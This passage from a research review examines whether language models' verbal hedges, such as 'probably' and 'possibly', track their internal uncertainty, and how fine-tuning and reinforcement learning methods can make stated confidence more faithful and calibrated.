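"Probably" has a higher value than "possibly" in all 11 sets, but the value for "possibly" ranges from 0.24 to 0.89. Answers hedged with "possibly" on a science exam are more stable than answers hedged with "probably" on SimpleQA.

Suppose a reader sees equal numbers of answers to SciQ and SimpleQA questions, and each hedging word appears equally often in both sets. "Probably" then corresponds to 0.77 on average and "possibly" to 0.68, a difference of 0.09. The same word differs by 0.36 or more between the two sets, about four times as much, so the reader learns more from knowing which set a question came from than from which word the model used.

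Combining the two question sets can even reverse the order of the hedges. Suppose the model writes "probably" in 20 science answers and 80 SimpleQA answers, and "possibly" in 80 science answers and 20 SimpleQA answers. "Probably" then averages 0.66 and "possibly" 0.79. A reader who took "possibly" as the weaker word would be wrong about the combined answers, even though the model ranked the words correctly on each set.

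The prompt may have caused part of this shift. A model that has to give a hedged answer to an easy question will hedge something it is sure of. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, though all its other samples gave the same answer. Its "likely" had a value of 0.96 on SciQ, while people in a survey typically took the word to mean about 0.70. Liu and Cohan found that, judged by how people would read the markers, unfaithful wording came mainly from those with high internal probability, which suggests that models often hedged needlessly in this test.

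The rank correlation for hedges makes these results look worse than they are. Among the six Qwen3-32B hedges that Liu and Cohan list in detail, "probably", "likely" and "presumably" all had higher values than "might" and "possibly" on 10 of the 11 sets, with SimpleQA the exception. "Probably" and "likely" never differed by more than 0.05. A rank correlation penalizes a model for swapping two such near-synonyms, which hardly matters to a reader. This model, at least, seems to have a stronger and a weaker group of hedges, and Liu and Cohan report several such levels in the larger models generally.

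### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model could hedge badly because it doesn't know which phrase suits which probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested only the choice of phrase. They gave nine models 100 sampled probabilities from a simulated forecast of an event such as a flood. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

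The researchers call a model consistent if it chooses the same phrase whenever it gets the same forecast. Their calibration score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, which is a looser standard than agreement with accuracy. The score drops if a model leaves phrases unused. Most models were fairly consistent, but only GPT-5.4 did very well on both measures for likelihood, with 1.0 for consistency and 0.96 for calibration. Qwen3-32B came next in calibration with 0.78. Stating the most likely value in the prompt, so that the models had no statistics to work out, didn't improve any model's score.

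For the certainty of the forecast, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The test was harsh on this measure because, under one version of the penalty, a model that used only two of the seven phrases could score at most 0.53, even with the phrases in perfect order. But even the widest forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible speaker would never call one "completely uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the phrases with the variance of each forecast instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

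The likelihood result is consistent with Petridis and colleagues' test of GPT-5.5. If strong models like these hedge badly about their own answers, the cause is probably not a lack of hedging vocabulary. Small models may well also lack that vocabulary.

### Hedges that predict errors

Some recent models tend to hedge more when their answers are wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small program on human ratings to score how confident a sentence sounds. They then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer sounded more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. The last column measures confidence by how much repeated samples agree in meaning, instead of by their wording. All figures are for SimpleQA.

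| Model | Wording, plain prompt | Wording, asked to hedge if unsure | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 53% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 82% | not given |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 81% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 70% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 57% | 73% |

Tao and colleagues present this as a more hopeful result than Yona and colleagues' finding that prompts hardly help. The two results are compatible because Tao and colleagues compared wording with accuracy, not with the model's own uncertainty. If a model hedges on hard topics, its hedges can predict its errors even if they don't follow that uncertainty. Tao and colleagues also counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so refusing questions it would have got wrong improved a model's score as much as hedging the answers. With the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's wording became a good guide to its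 errors, while GPT-5's remained close to useless.

### Which internal probability?

The hedges might still follow an internal probability that researchers failed to measure. On SimpleQA, Tao and colleagues found that sample agreement favored gpt-oss-120b's right answers over its wrong ones 78% of the time. For this open OpenAI model, the figure was 71% for the probability of the answer's tokens and 49% for P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer. Because these percentages differ, the measures must rank some answers differently. A hedge that looks misplaced by sample agreement could therefore fit P(True).

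For that model and question set, though, a hedge that followed P(True) wouldn't help a reader, because P(True) did no better than guessing. Marker confidence also avoids the objection, since it uses accuracy rather than an internal measure, and it too showed a weak rank order across tasks. Accuracy can't stand in for internal probability, but this finding makes it less likely that the poor results come only from sampling.

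Yona and colleagues extracted the bare claim from each answer before checking it against other samples, but Liu and Cohan's judge saw the whole sentence, including the hedge. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, and Liu and Cohan's method gave the sentence an internal probability of 1.00. Other samples may have agreed that the matter was uncertain without agreeing on Belgrade. A sentence that expresses low confidence is also harder to contradict than a plain one. Both effects would raise Liu and Cohan's values for low-confidence hedges and make markers look less distinct than they are. Removing the hedge before the comparison would show how much this matters.

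### What the tests imply about pretraining

Qwen3-32B shows a clear, stable order between its stronger and weaker hedges, which counts against the idea that it hedges at random or puts the same word in front of everything. But a model that hedged by topic, such as by writing "possibly" beside every rare name, could produce the same order. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare markers among questions on one topic.

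The shift between tasks is evidence that hedges don't fully follow the model's internal probabilities. Any word that covers a range of probabilities will shift somewhat in value between easy and hard questions, but a range from 0.24 to 0.89 covers most of the scale. We might expect roughly this if a model learned the order of the phrases from text, but nothing tied their values to its own uncertainty.

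These studies can't show that pretraining was responsible for either result, because every model in their main comparisons had been post-trained. Liu and Cohan chose post-trained models because they follow instructions well. Liu and colleagues tried some base models, found that they produced far fewer markers on the same questions, and left them out. Because the prompt told models to include a marker, this result is better evidence of how well base models follow instructions than of how they hedge.

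Post-training could have created the partial order by showing models many replies in which an assistant hedges sensibly, or it could have blurred a better order that already existed. To find out which happened, researchers could compare a base model with the assistant trained from it, as suggested earlier, and compute marker values for both.

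## What does it take to tie hedges to a model's own uncertainty?

A hedge in web text depends on what its author knew, so it matches a model's uncertainty only when the author and the model are unsure of the same things. Fine-tuning can remove this limitation because researchers can test a pretrained model first, then write training examples whose expressed confidence fits the results. Kang and colleagues did this with "I don't know" labels, and others have used graded levels of confidence.

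### Labels from the model's own accuracy

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the largest GPT-3 base model to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question. They grouped addition and subtraction questions by operation, number of digits and number format, measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type, and used that accuracy as the confidence label for every answer of that type. For example, GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the label for this answer was 19% because GPT-3 usually got questions of that type wrong.

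"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" didn't train GPT-3 on human confidence statements because GPT-3 and people find different things hard. This difference also made arithmetic a good test.

After about 10,000 training examples, the researchers tested the model on two new kinds of question. One involved multiplication and division, and the other had several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

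| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True" after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The fine-tuned model's calibration clearly transferred only to questions with several right answers. GPT-3 was right on these much more often than on the training questions, and the fine-tuned model raised its stated confidence, but not by enough to match. On multiplication and division, it did no better than if it had always stated the same confidence.

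Even the first result may depend a lot on simple cues. Lin and colleagues also built a formula that predicted GPT-3's accuracy from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The fine-tuned model was clearly better than the formula on multiplication and division (0.127 against 0.177, where lower is better), but hardly better on questions with several right answers (0.290 against 0.297). The model's scores in this comparison differ from those given above.

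Two results suggest that GPT-3 used information it already had from pretraining. With 50 worked examples in the prompt and no change to its weights, it was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. Fifty examples cover very few of the question types, so the model probably didn't learn to judge difficulty from them alone. To get this result, the researchers averaged the model's five most probable outputs, which may reveal finer distinctions than the number it would have written. Right and wrong answers were also fairly well separated in GPT-3's numerical representations of questions and answers, but those representations came from a version fine-tuned to compare meanings, and the researchers call this evidence tentative.

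Another version of the experiment used words instead of numbers as labels. Five arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam", worked very slightly better than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest". Pretraining could not have taught GPT-3 that "john" means low confidence, so in this case the labels didn't have to be words that already expressed confidence.

Like hedges in web text, these labels depend on the type of question, $t$, and not on the model's internal probability for the particular answer, $q$. A model that reproduced them perfectly would state the same confidence for its right and wrong answers to questions of the same type. The labels could fix the mismatch in the earlier example of specialists who rarely hedge, because the rates would come from the model's own errors, but they don't teach a model which answers within a subject are doubtful.

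### A hedge for each sampled answer

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, based each answer's hedge on the model's own estimate of whether the answer was true. They drew four answers to each question from Google's Gemini 1.0 models and had the model that produced each answer estimate the probability that it was true. To correct these estimates, they fitted a curve from estimated probability to actual accuracy on 1,000 to 2,000 questions with known answers. They then converted each corrected probability to a phrase, using a survey of how people interpret such phrases. For example, 0.7 might become "probably" and 0.3 might become "unlikely".

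After fine-tuning on these examples, both base and post-trained models used phrases that matched their accuracy well on new questions from the same two datasets. This result is more about calibration than faithfulness, because the estimates were corrected using the right answers. The method also depended on the model having a usable estimate to begin with. The models' estimates on TruthfulQA were poor even after correction, so Chaudhry and colleagues didn't use that dataset for fine-tuning.

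*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that works without correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question and sets each answer's confidence to the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. Suppose eight answers name Woody Allen as a film's director, and the other two name two different people. Each Woody Allen answer agrees with seven of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.78, which is expressed as "quite likely". Each of the other two agrees with none, so its confidence is 0, which is expressed as "impossible".

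All ten answers stay in the training data, so the method doesn't push the model toward its favorite. If $p(a\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $a$ to question $x$, and $h(a,x)$ is the hedge assigned to it, the target distribution over answers and hedges is

$$r(a,h\mid x)=p(a\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[h=h(a,x)].$$

Summing this target over the hedges gives back $p(a\mid x)$, so a model that learned it perfectly would give every answer as often as before and change only the hedges. In web text, both the answers and the hedges come from the text's authors.

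Eikema and colleagues trained three post-trained models on 5,654 PopQA questions. Faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.78 for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. It rose by similar amounts on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which were not in the training data. They report that accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the position of the hedge.

To see whether the model's answers had changed, they drew 20 answers to each PopQA question before and after training, grouped them by meaning and compared the group sizes. The difference was not much larger than between two sets of answers from the original model. When the hedge came after the answer, training changed the answers less than asking the original model to hedge did. Training therefore seems to have changed how the model expressed its beliefs much more than the beliefs themselves. But they made this comparison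 only on PopQA, and accuracy fell most on Natural Questions, where the answers may have shifted more.

The best place for the hedge differed between studies. Chaudhry and colleagues got the best calibration by putting it after the answer, and suggest that a hedge placed before the answer influences which answer follows. Eikema and colleagues got higher faithfulness by working the hedge into the sentence. Their printed examples mostly put it first, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen". One sample for the same question began with "almost impossible" and then named someone else. So the model may sometimes generate a hedge and then an answer to fit it, as in the earlier argument about word order.

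### How much would generic hedges achieve?

The gain from 0.52 to 0.78 is hard to interpret without a comparison with generic hedging, because a model that always expresses 0.5 confidence would score 0.75 on this measure.

We can make a rough version of this comparison from the published figures. On PopQA, the tuned model put "impossible" in 34% of its answers, "almost impossible" in 20%, "certain" in 2% and other phrases in the rest. We can calculate what these hedges would score if we shuffled them among the answers. To do this, we take each phrase at the middle of its range and assume internal probabilities are evenly spread, because the measure weights them roughly that way.

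| OLMo 2 13B on PopQA | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 |
| Prompt that asks for hedges | 0.58 |
| Tuned, hedge after the answer | 0.73 |
| Tuned, hedge worked into the sentence | 0.78 |
| The same hedges shuffled (calculated) | about 0.63 |
| "Possible" with every answer (calculated) | about 0.75 |

The tuned model scores only 0.03 more than a model that adds "possible" to everything, and the version with the hedge after the answer scores slightly less. But the tuned model's hedges vary widely, and shuffling them would lower its score by about 0.15. That drop is better evidence than the rise from 0.52 that the hedges carry information.

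The choice of phrases also makes the outputs odd. When its samples rarely agree, the tuned model gives its best guess in sentences like "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it", which reads as a denial. Training with a different list of phrases, from "highly improbable" to "definite", gave a faithfulness of 0.80, as did switching at random between the two lists during training. The particular words seem to matter little, as with Lin and colleagues' arbitrary names.

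### From an internal signal to words

If fine-tuning can change a model's hedges and leave its answers nearly alone, the model may already have the necessary information and lack only a way to express it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, looked for evidence of this inside a model. They used reinforcement learning to train it to state a confidence $p$ after its answer, with a reward of $2p-p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $a$ of being right, the expected reward is

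$$a(2p-p^2)-(1-a)p^2=a^2-(p-a)^2,$$

which is highest when the stated confidence equals $a$.

The training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model that always stated its average accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.23, so the trained model's stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones and was not just lower everywhere.

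Guo and colleagues then compared the model before and after training. Nearly all of the change in its next-token probabilities was at the digit that states the confidence, with hardly any in the reasoning before it. At that digit, the two versions represented the same inputs very similarly, scoring close to 1 in every layer on a scale where 1 means identically arranged. The researchers also read off the confidence that the last layers were heading toward. The original model moved toward high values for both right and wrong answers, while the trained model moved toward low values for many wrong ones. They conclude that the training mainly sharpened a late step that turns an existing signal into a stated confidence.

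A separate test supports the claim that the original model already had information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't convey. A small classifier using only that model's internal activity flagged 70% of its answers as likely errors. Of the flagged answers, 89% were wrong, compared with 73% of all answers. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which small adapters enabled base models to state a useful confidence. Guo and colleagues' original model appears to have been post-trained, so their results alone can't show that the signal came from pretraining.

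The similarity measure summarizes a whole arrangement of inputs, so it could miss a small new component. It's also unclear whether the conclusion applies to hedges. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write an "uncertain" marker at doubtful points in its reasoning. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Under these rewards, a model scores best on average if it uses the marker when its chance of being right is below about 57%.

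The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, but this time training also changed the model's later layers substantially. Guo and colleagues infer that the model had to build a new internal state to write the marker while it was still reasoning. A hedge such as "I think it's Lyon" also comes before the answer is complete, so learning to hedge may be more like learning to use the marker than learning to state a number at the end.

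### Confidence that a model rarely states

Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs that a model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects stated confidence in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. A model's confidence prior, in their terms, is the distribution of confidence values it states before such training. In Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, under 5% of responses to mathematics questions stated a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence.

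If a model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value earns an expected reward $u_i$, training changes the model's raw score for $c_i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where $J$ is the average reward over all the values it might state. A value that the model almost never states therefore gets almost no push, however good it would be. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.9 in 99% of its samples and 0.3 in the other 1%. Under the reward that Guo and colleagues used, the push toward 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times as strong.

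Wang and colleagues therefore added a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and labeled each response with a confidence, which was the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model got 60% of its attempts at a question right, a right response got a label of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They also used equal numbers of responses for every confidence value, so that the model would learn to state the whole range.

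The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with the same reward as in Guo and colleagues' experiment. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | Ranking, mathematics | ECE, other questions | Ranking, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 72% | 0.469 | 66% |
| Added fine-tuning only | 0.142 | 80% | 0.255 | 61% |
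| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 82% | 0.312 | 69% |
| Both | 0.086 | 86% | 0.182 | 71% |

The combination was best on every measure. It also helped when the model stated its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of as a number. In that setting, the expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics was 0.159, compared with 0.177 for reinforcement learning alone.

A narrow range of confidence values evidently hinders learning but doesn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues report that ranking failed to improve during reinforcement learning alone, yet on the mathematics tests it was 10 points higher afterward than in the untrained model. The added fine-tuning both widened the range of confidence values and matched them to the model's performance, so these comparisons can't show how much the wider range contributed by itself. One could find out by giving a model equally varied confidence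 values, placed at random, before the same reinforcement learning.

The second row of the table gives another reason not to rely on ECE. On questions outside mathematics, fine-tuning alone nearly halved the calibration error but made the ranking worse. The model became less overconfident, but its confidence became a worse guide to which of its answers were wrong.

### What is left for pretraining text to do

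If these accounts are right, a model seems to acquire information about its own uncertainty by learning to predict answers, whether or not writers hedge them. Later training connects that information to words. Hedged text could still supply the hedging words, their rough order from weak to strong, and a habit of using the whole range.

A habit of hedging could help reinforcement learning teach a model to express its uncertainty, even if the hedges initially carry no information about that uncertainty. Two base models could be equally good at answering questions but differ in how often they hedge. One has seen so few hedged answers that it writes "this is only a guess" once in 10,000 answers, while the other writes it in 5% of its answers, more or less at random. Reinforcement learning that rewards well-placed hedges would have plenty of examples from the second model to strengthen or weaken,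 and almost none from the first. If post-training first penalizes hedges, as preference training seems to do, the model may lose much of this habit before well-placed hedges are rewarded.

All of this is an inference, since Wang and colleagues studied post-trained models, and nobody has traced those models' narrow range of confidence to pretraining text. Fine-tuning alone can also set the range. Lin and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 seemed to state a percentage only if that exact percentage had appeared in its fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning can also determine which words a model uses to express confidence, as the arbitrary names show.

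Pretraining text probably matters more for making hedges sound natural than for matching them to a model's uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to give each sentence a number that matches how consistently it gives the same answer. A second language model then uses these numbers to rewrite the text with suitable hedges. In human evaluations, the rewritten text beat the strongest alternative an average of 96% of the time on qualities such as naturalness. The second model could hardly do this without having learned how people hedge from a great deal of human writing, but it doesn't have to estimate the first model's uncertainty, because the numbers supply that.

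### Would badly matched hedges fail?

Models learn from well-matched hedges, but this doesn't rule out their also learning from the hedges in ordinary text. Chaudhry and colleagues warn that hedges inconsistent with a model's knowledge could teach it to hedge in the wrong places, but they didn't test this. None of the main comparisons in these studies includes a model trained on the same hedges attached to random answers. The closest control is Kang and colleagues' third model, which was trained with misplaced "I don't know" labels and didn't learn when to give that answer.

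Random hedges would also be a poor substitute for those in web text, where authors' uncertainty partly overlaps with the model's. A fairer control would base the hedges on another model with some of the same knowledge. Researchers could generate answers with OLMo 2 13B and choose each hedge by how often the other model's samples agree with that answer. The hedges would then reflect real uncertainty, but the other model's rather than that of the model being trained.

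To test whether a model needs hedges matched to its own uncertainty, researchers could train it on four versions of the data, with hedges matched to the model itself, matched to another model, shuffled among questions of the same type, or shuffled among all questions. The most informative test questions would be those that only one of the two models can answer. If training on the other model's hedges worked nearly as well on these questions as training on its own, a model could learn faithful hedging from another model's uncertainty, and might learn it from human hedges too. If the trained model instead hedged where the other model was unsure, this would be strong evidence that faithful hedging needs targets based on the model's own performance. The experiment would take little compute, since Eikema and colleagues needed about 15 hours to generate their training data and 2.5 hours on one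 chip to fine-tune a model.
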